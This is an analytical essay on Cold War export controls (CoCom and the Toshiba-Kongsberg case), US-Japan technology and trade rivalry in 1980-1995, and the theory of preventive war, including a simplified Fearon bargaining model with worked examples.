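The Cold War embargo involved many more governments. In 1949 the United States passed the Export Control Act and agreed with its allies to set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, which began work in Paris in January 1950. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and by 1989 there were seventeen. They restricted sales to the Soviet Union, its allies and China until they disbanded the committee in 1994.

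As Wrubel (1989) explains in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, CoCom kept three lists, covering nuclear items, munitions and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government. If that government favoured the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, which any other member could block. Each government could decide for itself on the less sensitive dual-use items, which made up roughly half of that list.

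CoCom had no founding treaty and no power to punish members. Each government policed its own exporters and decided whether to tell the committee about a sale. The permanent staff numbered about a dozen, with a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. The United States had some leverage early on through the Battle Act of 1951, which denied American aid to countries that let strategic goods go to communist states.

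A 1976 case illustrates the weakness. An American toolmaker, the Cyril Bath Company, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The American government refused, then changed its mind because a French company was already selling such presses to the Soviets. But France had never asked CoCom for permission and would not admit to the sales, so CoCom treated the presses as unavailable elsewhere and rejected the American request. The American company lost the order, although the Soviet Union already had the technology.

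### Economic warfare or a strategic embargo

CoCom's members disagreed from the start about the embargo's purpose. In *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno (1993) distinguishes economic warfare, which aims to weaken the rival's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which covers only goods of direct military value. He dates the rise and decline of economic warfare to CoCom's first decade.

The case for a broad embargo is that almost any import can help a country prepare for war. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, notes that the embargoes of both world wars ended up covering nearly everything for this reason. An expert panel made a similar point in the National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* (1987), noting that a Soviet government that can buy subsidised grain can move workers and money from farms to arms factories. This reasoning sets no limit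 on an embargo, and the panel found no agreed test for which technologies were critical. It recommended that, in practice, governments control only those they could easily identify with military uses.

A broad embargo also needs allies' cooperation. American officials generally wanted tighter restrictions than their allies did (Mastanduno 1990, *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*). Western Europe traded more with the Soviet bloc than the United States did, and its governments hoped that trade would improve relations. CoCom's members shortened the embargo lists in 1954 and again in 1958. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) compare CoCom with American chip controls since 2018. They judge that the narrower embargo worked reasonably well during the 1960s.

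In the 1970s, as relations with the Soviet Union improved, governments asked for more and more exceptions to the embargo, eventually thousands a year. The Nixon administration let the American firm Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. When the United States made exceptions for its own companies, its allies asked for more too.

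A 1976 report for the US Defense Department, known as the Bucy report, meanwhile argued that the West should worry less about finished products than about the knowledge needed to design and manufacture them. This made sense, since a rival who learns to make computers can produce thousands of them. But civilian and military factories use the same manufacturing knowledge, so the new approach greatly expanded what American defence officials wanted to restrict. Their list of critical technologies eventually ran to 800 pages. In the 1980s the department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

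The disagreement between the United States and its European allies became a crisis after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. European companies were helping to build a pipeline to bring Soviet gas to Western Europe, and the United States tried to stop them from supplying equipment that used American technology. European governments saw this as an attempt to apply American law on their territory and told their companies to honour the contracts. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, complained of being wounded by a friend.

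### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The best-known breach of the embargo began when John Walker, an American naval officer spying for the Soviet Union, revealed that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation began looking for machines that could cut smoother propeller blades. It approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, through a small trading firm. Lind and Mastanduno write that Toshiba had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment.

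The contracts, signed in 1981, covered four milling machines, each two storeys high and weighing about 220 tonnes. Toshiba Machine charged $17.4 million for them, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that guided the cutting. CoCom banned the sale of machines that could move a tool along three or more axes at once. These machines had nine axes, so the companies told their governments that the machines had two and were going to a civilian plant. Two of the machines were running in a Leningrad shipyard by the end of 1983, and Toshiba Machine later supplied four smaller ones disguised as drilling equipment.

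American officials first raised the matter with Japan in 1986, and Japan denied it until the following year. *The Toshiba Case* (CIA, 1990), an analyst's personal account, describes the dispute that followed in Washington. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, the parent company's chairman and president resigned, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm. Congress added American sanctions in August 1988.

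Estimates of the damage to Western defences varied widely. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* gives a Pentagon figure of at least $1 billion. A Pentagon official whom Wrubel cites estimated that the Soviets gained seven to ten years of propeller development and that countering this would cost $25 billion to $30 billion. King's College London found claims as high as $100 billion. In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* (2025), the American diplomat Darrow Merton traces the $30 billion figure mainly to an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. Many officials who made such claims had something to gain. The CIA analyst recalls that people in the Defense Department leaked intelligence about the sale to argue for more spending on submarines.

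It is also unclear how much the machines contributed. The Soviet Victor III submarines were quieter than their predecessors, but they entered service in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. American officials first thought that the nine-axis machines had cut submarine propellers, but later decided that the smaller machines had done so and that the nine-axis ones made propellers for aircraft carriers. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The sale was a serious breach, but the evidence does not support an estimate of the years or dollars lost as a result.

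### How far the embargo held the Soviet Union back

Several officials and scholars tried to measure the Soviet lag in electronics or to judge what the embargo had contributed.

| Estimate | Size of the lag | Role of the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the Defense Department (1978) | 2 to 5 years in electronics | Contributed to the lag |
| Philip Hanson, economist (1981) | No figure | "Probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development |
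| Defense Department (mid-1980s) | Fell from 10–12 years to 4–6 in microelectronics over about a decade | Soviet acquisition of Western technology narrowed the lag |
| CIA (1986) | 8 to 9 years in semiconductors | "Possibly" a factor |

The two estimates from the mid-1980s differ by several years, perhaps because one analyst compared the best chips and the other compared what factories could produce in quantity. More importantly, none of these estimates shows how much of the lag the embargo caused, because that would require knowing how the Soviet Union would have done if it had been free to buy what it wanted.

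Western technology still reached the Soviet Union despite the embargo. In 1982 a deputy director of the CIA said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had. The National Academies panel pointed out that export controls could not prevent spying. The Defense Department based its estimate of the narrowing gap on papers from a Soviet source code-named Farewell, which described the scale of the spying.

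Soviet industry often made poor use of what it obtained. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but Merton cites a 1975 survey in which 85 percent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new equipment meant interrupting production for an uncertain gain. Hanson found that importing chemical plants had left the Soviet chemical industry dependent on foreign suppliers. In one case Soviet managers made a British exporter rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say that the valve should be turned anticlockwise three times with both hands. Soviet organisations also competed with each other for restricted technology, according to archives cited in ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

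Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system was a bigger obstacle than CoCom. Cappiello (2010), in a master's thesis on computers in the 1960s, gives the embargo more weight. She argues that Soviet leaders changed their technology policy in response to Western controls, and that the two sides' policies together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's computers, which kept them behind because IBM had moved on by the time a copy was ready. If the embargo pushed them towards copying, it indirectly caused some of what looks like Soviet mismanagement. But they might have copied IBM anyway, because it saved money on research.

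### When denial delays a rival

The United States and France gained a great deal from a few skilled immigrants, while the Soviet Union gained less from acquiring machines and documents on an enormous scale. The difference probably lies in who received the technology. Slater found a merchant who expected to profit from his knowledge and craftsmen who could build what he described. Soviet engineers were highly trained, but the managers who would have used their work had little to gain from it. A rival's ability to imitate technology seems to matter more than how much it obtains, although two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

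Technology that depends on tacit skill spreads slowly as long as the people with that skill stay at home. Britain could not keep its skilled workers at home, while few Western engineers wanted to settle in the Soviet Union. Keeping skilled people in, or foreigners out, also has drawbacks. The National Academies panel warned against excluding foreign researchers from American laboratories because they contributed to American innovation. Excluding them would therefore weaken the activity that Gilpin thought most likely to restore a leader's position.

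A ban is easier to enforce when there are few suppliers, but that was not enough for Britain, because craftsmen elsewhere could copy a spinning machine. Toshiba's milling machines were much harder to replace, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers went to the Soviet Union six times to install them. A seller of such equipment can still cause trouble for the buyer after delivery by refusing spare parts and repairs, as Norway did with Kongsberg's computers. By contrast, common memory chips and personal computers were cheap and sold in large numbers, and the National Academies panel thought it impractical to control them because too many firms and countries handled them.

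An embargo works only if every country that can supply the technology restricts it. The panel wanted newly industrialising countries to adopt CoCom's standards for their own products, and Wrubel names Sweden, Austria and Switzerland as routes by which restricted goods reached the Soviet bloc. Conditions favoured agreement within CoCom, because its members faced a common military threat and the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of their trade. The Soviet Union had also partly isolated itself. As the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* points out, Stalin had kept his bloc out of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for European recovery. A rival that buys a lot from the leader's allies is harder to isolate, because each ally loses more by complying.

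The value of a delay also depends on how fast the technology improves. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a rival six years behind makes chips with one-eighth as many. A six-year delay in copying a machine that hardly changes harms the rival much less, and the gap closes once the rival has the machine. This fits Krugman's model of diffusion.

American satellite makers are a later example of how denying technology to a rival can cost the leader's own companies sales. In 1999 the United States tightened controls on satellite exports to keep the technology from China, and foreign manufacturers began redesigning their products to avoid American parts. Lind and Mastanduno report that American firms' share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Merton gives a steeper fall, from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, and says the controls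 helped European competitors.

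## The United States and Japan, 1980 to 1995

CoCom was meant to keep technology from an enemy, but by the 1980s the strongest technological rival of the United States was Japan, a CoCom member. Japan depended on American forces for its defence and had been catching up for three decades. Its economy grew from about 6 percent of the size of the American one in 1953 to 59 percent in 1988, according to *Declining American Leadership in the World Economy* (Krasner 1990). These figures use current exchange rates, and the jump from 36 percent in 1986 to 59 percent in 1988 came mainly from a rise in the yen. Adjusted for prices, Japanese output per head rose from 11 percent of the American level in 1953 to 71 percent in 1986.

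The United States had wanted Japan's economy to grow. Krasner argues that American leaders built up Japan and Western Europe because they wanted reliable allies against communism and thought economic weakness led to dictatorship. They paid little attention to their own country's relative position, and he thinks only a state with an enormous lead could have done so.

In *The Political Economy of International Relations* (1987), Gilpin presented Japan's rise as a challenge to the open world economy, whose centre he thought was moving from the Atlantic to the Pacific. He also wrote that Japan was "subsidising" American hegemony. Japanese investors were lending the United States much of the money it needed to cover its large budget deficits, which helped pay for the forces that defended Japan.

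Japanese lending to the United States helped Japan's exporters. Irwin (2017) explains in *Trade Shocks and Response, 1979–1992* that Japan let its investors buy foreign assets freely from December 1980, and that high American interest rates attracted them. To buy American assets, they first had to buy dollars, which raised the dollar's value against the yen and made Japanese goods cheaper for Americans.

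Gilpin expected more regional blocs and more protection for selected industries. In a passage that Schutte quotes, he wrote that a major motive of the new trade policies was to stop foreign economies from appropriating American technologies and the profits from them, a motive close to denial.

### Memory chips

Japan's gains in semiconductors caused particular alarm. According to Irwin, Japanese firms' share of world semiconductor revenue rose from 28 percent to 46 percent between 1978 and 1986, while American firms' share fell from 55 percent to 40 percent. Japan's share reached about half within the next few years.

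The change was greatest in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips, which hold a computer's working data. In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin (1996) reports that Japan's share of the world DRAM market rose from under 30 percent in 1978 to a peak of 75 percent in 1986. The American share fell from 70 percent to 20 percent.

DRAMs suited Japanese firms. Different companies' chips were almost interchangeable, so success depended less on original design than on making large numbers with few defects. A new generation arrived about every three years, and a firm had to recover its research and factory costs before the next one. Each additional chip cost little to make, which tempted firms to cut prices whenever demand was weak. When demand fell in 1984 and 1985, Japanese producers could keep going because they had close ties to large banks. Nearly all the American producers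 left the DRAM market.

DRAMs made up only 7 percent of American semiconductor purchases in 1985, so the loss was smaller than it appeared from market-share figures. But many Americans saw it as a threat to military power as well as to sales. Borrus and Zysman (1991) argued in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security* that falling behind in technology would soon undermine the exercise of American power. The Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara had encouraged such fears in 1989 by writing that Japan could upset the military balance if it sold its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

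Many Americans credited Japan's success to its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which subsidised research and guided investment in favoured industries. But Irwin points out that Japan's car and consumer electronics industries succeeded without being singled out for government help.

### The American response

The Reagan administration acted first on cars. Higher oil prices had turned American buyers towards small Japanese models, and about 300,000 American carworkers had lost their jobs. In 1981, with Congress considering a quota, Japan agreed to a "voluntary export restraint", limiting its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, nearly 8 percent fewer than in 1980. Exporters usually prefer such a restraint to a tariff because they can raise their prices and keep the extra money.

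The limit on Japanese car exports to the United States probably made no difference in 1981 and 1982, when a recession had already reduced demand. Once it began to reduce sales, Japanese companies increasingly avoided it by building cars in the United States. William Niskanen, one of Reagan's economic advisers, described the administration's strategy as building a five-foot trade wall so that Congress would not build a ten-foot one.

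The strong dollar hurt more industries than any Japanese product did. It rose about 40 percent against other currencies in real terms between 1980 and 1985. In the Plaza Accord of September 1985, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain agreed to help the United States bring it down, partly through coordinated currency trading by their central banks. Treasury Secretary James Baker later recalled that his leverage was the prospect of Congress raising trade barriers if they refused. The dollar had already started to fall in February, so the accord does not explain the whole decline.

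In June 1985 the US Semiconductor Industry Association complained that Japan's market was closed to foreign producers. American firms also accused Japanese producers of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the home price. Japan faced tariffs if the complaints succeeded. In 1986 it signed a five-year agreement in which it promised to enforce minimum export prices and encourage its companies to buy more foreign chips.

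The target for foreign sales was in a secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). In it, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, and said this "can be realized". American officials treated these words as a commitment, but Japan denied having made one, and the Americans could not publish the letter to support their case.

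MITI had no legal power to make companies cut production, and cheap chips continued to reach other countries. Smugglers took some into the United States, where prices were higher. Irwin reports that about 25,000 chips would fit in the boot of a car. In March 1987 the CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki Electric into selling chips in Hong Kong below the minimum price, and American negotiators showed the invoices to Japanese officials.

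On 17 April 1987 Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed $135 million of this to dumping and $165 million to lack of progress on foreign sales. It lifted the last of the tariffs in 1991, when the two governments renewed the agreement.

Foreign firms' share of the Japanese market rose from 8.5 percent in mid-1986 to 20.2 percent at the end of 1992. The agreement probably accounts for some of the increase. Before the renewal, Tech Monitor reported that Japanese officials or executives privately accepted that the share would have been lower without the agreement. It reported the share at that time as 13.1 percent by the American count and 17.9 percent by the Japanese one.

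The minimum prices worked less well for the United States. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that they hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. They guaranteed high profits to memory producers, about 90 percent of which were Japanese by his figures. They also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for chips than their foreign competitors did. Irwin cites a rough estimate that American chip makers gained $260 million, foreign chip makers gained $835 million and buyers lost $1.2 billion.

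The United States also tried to improve its own manufacturing. In 1987 fourteen American semiconductor companies formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, which received about $100 million a year from the Defense Department. In 1992 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, judged that SEMATECH had shown such a consortium could help improve an industry's technological position, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*.

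Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow reached a less favourable view in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*. They tested whether SEMATECH led its members to do more research that benefits the whole industry, or just let them share work that each would otherwise have done separately. Members' research spending fell slightly relative to sales, which suggests sharing. Sharing saves companies money, so they have a reason to fund it without a subsidy. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the measured effect as small and only marginally significant, so the finding does not settle whether the subsidy was worthwhile.

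The dispute over the FS-X, a fighter aircraft for Japan's air force, was about keeping American technology from an ally. American officials persuaded Japan to develop a modified F-16 with the United States instead of designing its own aircraft. They also hoped to prevent an independent Japanese arms industry that could support a more independent security policy, according to RAND's *Conflicting U.S. Objectives in Weapon System Codevelopment*. When the agreement reached Congress in early 1989, critics called it a giveaway to the country's toughest economic rival. President George H. W. Bush's administration reopened the terms, secured about 40 percent of the production work for American companies, and withheld some of the aircraft's software.

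| Measure | Closest of the five responses | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Car export restraint, 1981 | Innovate faster | Loosely: it gave carmakers time to improve but did not require them to |
| Plaza Accord, 1985 | Enlist allies | Well, although one of the allies was the challenger |
| Semiconductor agreement, 1986 | Innovate faster | Loosely: higher prices and sales could pay for research |
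| Tariffs, 1987 | Deny | Loosely: they closed a market but withheld no technology |
| SEMATECH, 1987 | Innovate faster | Well |
| FS-X, 1988–89 | Enlist allies, then deny | Well |

### The relative-gains debate

At the same time, political scientists were arguing about whether a state should care if its partner gains more from a deal than it does. Liberals such as Robert Keohane thought governments could cooperate if each expected to benefit repeatedly, and that international institutions could help by exposing governments that cheated. Joseph Grieco replied in 1988 that a state also has to worry about what its partner will do with a larger gain.

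Suppose a trade agreement is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to Japan, and that without it both get nothing. Grieco wrote a state's satisfaction with such a deal as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it minds a gap in the partner's favour. For the United States this comes to 3 − 2k. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 2 and the United States accepts. If k is more than 1.5, its value is negative and the United States refuses, giving up a gain of 3 to stop Japan from getting 5. Grieco expected k to be low between close allies and high between rivals.

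Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation less when there are more states. If three countries that gain nothing from the agreement are added, and the United States compares its gain with the average of the other four, that average is 1.25. The deal is then worth 3 + 1.75k to the United States, which accepts it however much weight (k) it puts on relative gains. This result depends on giving every country equal weight. If Japan is the only rival that matters, the deal is again worth 3 − 2k.

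Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, also published in 1991, traced the concern about others' gains to the conditions states face and questioned whether explaining it required a special dislike of those gains. In the same example, suppose the United States cares only about its own total, and Japan could use its larger gain to build forces and later take 4 from the United States. If Japan would lose only 1 in the fighting, it would attack, leaving the United States with 3 − 4 = −1, so the United States should refuse the agreement. If Japan would lose 10, it would not attack, and the United States could safely accept.

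The political scientist Steven Miller argues in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) that much of the debate was about which preferences to assume, a question no evidence could settle. Powell's version can at least be tested, since concern about relative gains should increase with the danger of war.

On that reasoning, the United States should have worried little about Japan. In a 1991 article, Michael Mastanduno compared the U.S. response in disputes over the FS-X fighter, satellites and high-definition television. Officials and members of Congress raised concerns about Japan's relative gains in all three. The government acted on those concerns in the FS-X case. In the satellite dispute, it threatened trade sanctions until Japan opened government satellite purchases to foreign bidders.

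In television, however, American companies wanted public money to compete with a Japanese system, and the Bush administration refused because it opposed supporting chosen industries. Concern about relative gains therefore affected policy mainly when officials could act on it in ways that fitted their economic beliefs. The refusal did little harm, because American engineers soon developed a digital system that made the Japanese one obsolete.

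Powell's reasoning could still explain some of the concern if Japan could use its gains against the United States without force. The price of a common DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, and Irwin cites evidence that Japanese firms were tacitly colluding. But surging demand for computers was a major reason for the rise, and the agreement the United States had demanded encouraged the collusion.

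In 1993 the debate widened to whether the United States needed to stay ahead at all. Jervis (1993), in *International Primacy*, asked whether the lead was worth the effort now that the most powerful countries no longer expected to fight each other. Huntington (1993), in *Why International Primacy Matters*, replied that it was. He argued that economic strength gives a state power over other governments' decisions, that Japan was deliberately pursuing economic dominance, and that a world without American primacy would be more violent and less democratic. His concern about Japan was unusual. According to *Less is More*, in The National Interest, most advocates of a very active American role abroad were unconcerned about Japan's economic gains.

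In *Theories of War in an Era of Leading-Power Peace*, Jervis later described the United States, Western Europe and Japan as a security community, a group of countries among which war is unthinkable. Huntington could accept this and still want the United States to lead, because he thought economic power mattered even when war was not a prospect. But his case needed evidence that Japan could use its wealth to seriously harm the United States, and the disputes of the 1980s provided little.

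### Why Japan fell back

American companies had regained the lead in world semiconductor sales by 1993. By then the Japanese economy was weak. Share prices fell by more than 60 percent between the end of 1989 and August 1992, land prices fell too, and the economy grew by only about 1 percent a year from 1992 to 1995.

Direct trade pressure was too limited to have caused this. The 1987 tariffs covered less than half a percent of U.S. imports from Japan that year. Irwin reports that only six of twenty-seven agreements to open particular Japanese markets increased trade. The minimum chip prices helped Japanese producers for a while, and market analysts estimated their 1988 profits on one generation of DRAMs at $1.2 billion.

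The Plaza Accord more plausibly hurt Japan. The yen roughly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and the end of 1987, which threatened Japanese exporters, and the Bank of Japan cut interest rates to support the economy. Cheap credit then helped push share and land prices to unsustainable levels. West Germany's currency also rose sharply after the accord, but it had no comparable crash. Japan's own decisions, including keeping interest rates very low until 1989 and leaving banks with bad loans for years afterwards, probably mattered more.

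The financial crisis explains Japan's economic slowdown better than it explains the loss of its lead in memory chips. Samsung and other South Korean companies were already investing heavily in DRAMs, and the high prices that followed the 1986 agreement sped up their entry. By the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer. American policy thus helped weaken Japan's position in memory chips, but it did so by enriching South Korean competitors and brought no American firm back into the DRAM business. Several companies tried to set up a joint producer, U.S. Memories, but the plan collapsed in January 1990 because too few buyers would commit to it.

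American firms recovered mainly by making other products. Intel gave up DRAMs in 1985 and concentrated on microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. Microprocessors depended more on original design than DRAMs did, and once software existed for one design, customers were reluctant to switch to another. In 1984 data processing accounted for 44 percent of American demand for semiconductors, while consumer electronics accounted for 47 percent of Japanese demand. American firms were therefore better placed to profit as personal computers spread. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding instead stresses how slowly computing spread through the rest of Japan's economy.

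Schutte sees this recovery as the rejuvenation that Gilpin had doubted, and says the Reagan administration had the political will to bring it about. In his account, high interest rates brought capital back, trade restrictions slowed Japanese competitors, and public spending on military technology supported new industries such as microelectronics and biotechnology.

He is right that Gilpin underestimated American innovation, but his account makes the recovery look more planned than it was. The high interest rates that attracted capital also raised the dollar, which Irwin considers the main problem for American manufacturers. The Plaza Accord was partly an attempt to undo that damage. Irwin also finds that trade protection did very little to help the industries it covered. Military demand, which had been very important to the chip industry, fell from about half of American semiconductor shipments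 in the early 1960s to only 10 percent by 1981. Much of the innovation that restored the American position came from companies that had lost one market and moved to another.

### What the alliance changed

Japan depended on the United States for military protection and export sales, which gave the Americans unusual influence over a rival. Under American pressure, Japan limited its exports, helped raise the value of the yen and changed its plans for a fighter jet. It resisted many American demands, but it had no other protector. A rival outside the alliance would have much less reason to give way, and could retaliate without risking the loss of American military support.

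The alliance also made losing an industry less serious. The United States might lose money and bargaining power if Japan led in memory chips, but few American officials expected Japan to use the chips in a war against their country. In terms of Powell's example, the cost of fighting was very high. If the challenger is also a military rival, the same gap in gains is more dangerous, and the leader has a stronger reason to withhold technology even when doing so hurts its own firms.

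American companies were divided too. IBM and Texas Instruments had large investments in Japan and were wary of a dispute, and computer makers organised in 1989 to oppose the minimum chip prices. Because Japan was not an enemy, these companies could treat the imports as a question of cost, which would have been harder if the government had been able to present them as a military threat.

Japan never came close enough to overtaking the United States to show how a leader responds when that happens. Organski's successors say parity begins when a challenger has 80 percent of the leader's power. Japan's output stayed below that share of American output even in 1995, when a very strong yen inflated the comparison. Because Japan had about half as many people, it would have needed about twice the American output per head to match the United States.

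## Why a declining leader might attack first: the theory of preventive war, 1987 to 2014

In the 1980s, American leaders did not consider using force to stop the rise of Japan, an ally. When the rival is an enemy, a dominant state may decide that it is better to fight now than to wait. Gilpin had included preventive war among a declining state's options, but he did not work out exactly when a state would choose it. Several political scientists began studying that question in the late 1980s.

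### Levy on the preventive motive

In 1987 Levy proposed treating prevention as a motive that contributes to wars rather than as a type of war. Most wars have several causes, and the label "preventive war" hides the others. In 2011 he wrote that he could think of no war for which the preventive motive had been a sufficient cause.

Levy thought the strength of the preventive motive depended on four expectations: how fast the state's relative military power will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win a war now with acceptable losses. The expectation of a later war was particularly strong in Germany before 1914. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, said in 1912 that war was unavoidable and that it had better come soon.

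A state has little reason to attack if it would probably lose now, or if its advantage over a weak rival is so large that the threat is not yet urgent. Levy therefore expected the motive for preventive war to be strongest between these extremes. He also drew on experiments showing that people will pay more to avoid a loss than to obtain an equal gain, which suggests that a declining leader may take risks that a rising one would not.

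These expectations explain why a leader might want a war, but not why the two sides fail to settle. If both know that the challenger will be stronger in ten years, they could agree now on terms that reflect that shift and avoid the destruction of a war.

### Fearon and the commitment problem

Fearon (1995) started from this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* and explained it with the commitment problem, in which nobody can hold the challenger to a promise of moderation once it is strong.

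On this account, the leader may attack even if it never expects the challenger to do so, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled much of the Gulf's oil, it could have demanded a great deal from countries that needed the oil.

Fearon also applied the argument to 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would support Slav nationalism in the Balkans and so weaken Austria-Hungary. Russia might have benefited from promising restraint, but the promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia could press harder and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Fearon did not think this problem caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear of decline made them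 more willing to risk war if it did not.

### When no offer can prevent war

A simplified version of Fearon's model has two periods. In each, a leader and a challenger divide something worth 1, such as the revenue of a disputed region. If they fight, the leader wins with probability p_H in the first period or p_L in the second, and the winner keeps everything from then on. War costs the leader c_A and the challenger c_B.

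If the leader attacks now, it can expect 2p_H − c_A.

If the leader waits, the challenger can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, the challenger could expect 1 − p_L − c_B from fighting, so it will not accept less than that, which leaves the leader at most p_L + c_B. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p_L + c_B to the leader.

No offer can prevent war if attacking is worth more than this:

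2p_H − p_L − (c_A + c_B) > 1

| Example | p_H | p_L | Joint costs | Left-hand side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | War |
| Milder decline | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Peace |
| Steep decline, softened by denial | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.95 | Peace |
| Largest possible decline, very costly war | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Peace |

In the first example, the challenger could hand over everything it has today and the leader would still do better by fighting.

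The last example shows why nuclear weapons matter. The largest possible value of 2p_H − p_L is 2, when the leader is certain to win now and certain to lose later, so no shift in power can satisfy the condition once joint costs exceed 1. The joint costs of a war between two nuclear-armed states would be far higher than that.

The formula assumes that the leader will get the best bargain it could hope for later. In Fearon's model the rising state makes the offers, so the leader gets only p_L − c_A in the second period. The condition for war in the two-period example then becomes 2p_H − p_L > 1, which is met if the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.6. But a leader whose costs exceed 1 will not attack, because war would bring it at most 2 before costs and the challenger can offer it 1 immediately. The dangerous time is before the challenger has nuclear weapons, when the leader's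 costs may still be low enough for it to attack.

The third example illustrates how denial could prevent a war. Suppose export controls slow the challenger's weapons industry, so that the leader's later chance of victory is 0.55 instead of 0.4. The left-hand side falls from 1.1 to 0.95, and the leader no longer has a reason to attack. Any measure that kept p_L at 0.5 or above would have the same effect.

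In *Sanctions and Preventive War* (2017), McCormack and Pascoe reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which sanctions smooth out shifts in power that would otherwise lead to war. But according to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of their work, sanctions that are too weak or too destructive can make war more likely. Weak sanctions might raise p_L only to 0.45, which would leave the leader with a motive to attack. Very destructive sanctions can give the challenger a reason to fight before the sanctions take full effect.

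Japan in 1941 is the best-known case of a weaker state attacking because it expected its position to get worse. It was short of resources and feared that trade restrictions would cut it off from them. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, discuss why weaker states start such wars. The two-period formula cannot explain them, because a state with less than an even chance of winning never satisfies it. Over many periods, however, one period's concessions count for less, and even a weak state may choose to risk a war rather than accept a long decline.

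### Copeland: which states start major wars

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that fear of decline is the main cause of major wars, and that the state most likely to start one is the strongest military power when it expects to decline. This can be a different state from the one with the most influence over international rules, which in 1914 was still Britain, even though Germany had the strongest army.

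Copeland distinguished between military power, economic power and potential power, such as population and territory. A state can lead in military power and expect to fall behind in the other two. He cited estimates that in 1914 Germany was almost as powerful as Britain, France and Russia combined. German leaders still feared Russia, which had far more people and land and was industrialising quickly.

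The number of great powers also matters in his theory. If there are several, an attacker may have to fight a coalition, so it needs to be much stronger than any other single power. If there are only two, a declining state may attack when it is equal to its rival or somewhat weaker. In either case, war is more likely when leaders believe that the decline will be deep and that they cannot stop it.

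A declining leader can also try hard-line policies short of war, such as an arms race or a confrontation over a disputed city. According to adambrown.info's summary of *The Origins of Major War*, Copeland argues that leaders weigh how far such policies would slow the decline against the risk of causing an unintended war. They also consider how likely the rival is to attack later if they do nothing. Copeland uses this reasoning to explain crises as well as wars, arguing that in each of the main crises of the early Cold War, the side that expected to decline began the dangerous phase.

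Copeland claims that a declining power brought on both world wars and seven earlier major wars. If he is right, these wars are strong evidence against Organski's original view that the challenger attacks while it is still rising. But a set of major wars cannot show how often declining states chose peace. The Second World War is also a difficult case for a theory in which states seek only security, because Hitler also had ideological reasons for conquest.

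### Powell: the size and speed of the shift

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that Fearon's condition is a case of a more general one. Bargaining fails when one side's power grows by more in a single period than the two sides together would save by not fighting. In the first example above, what the challenger could secure by fighting rises by 0.4 between the two periods, while peace saves the two sides only 0.3 together. With the milder decline, it rises by only 0.2, so a peaceful bargain can satisfy the leader.

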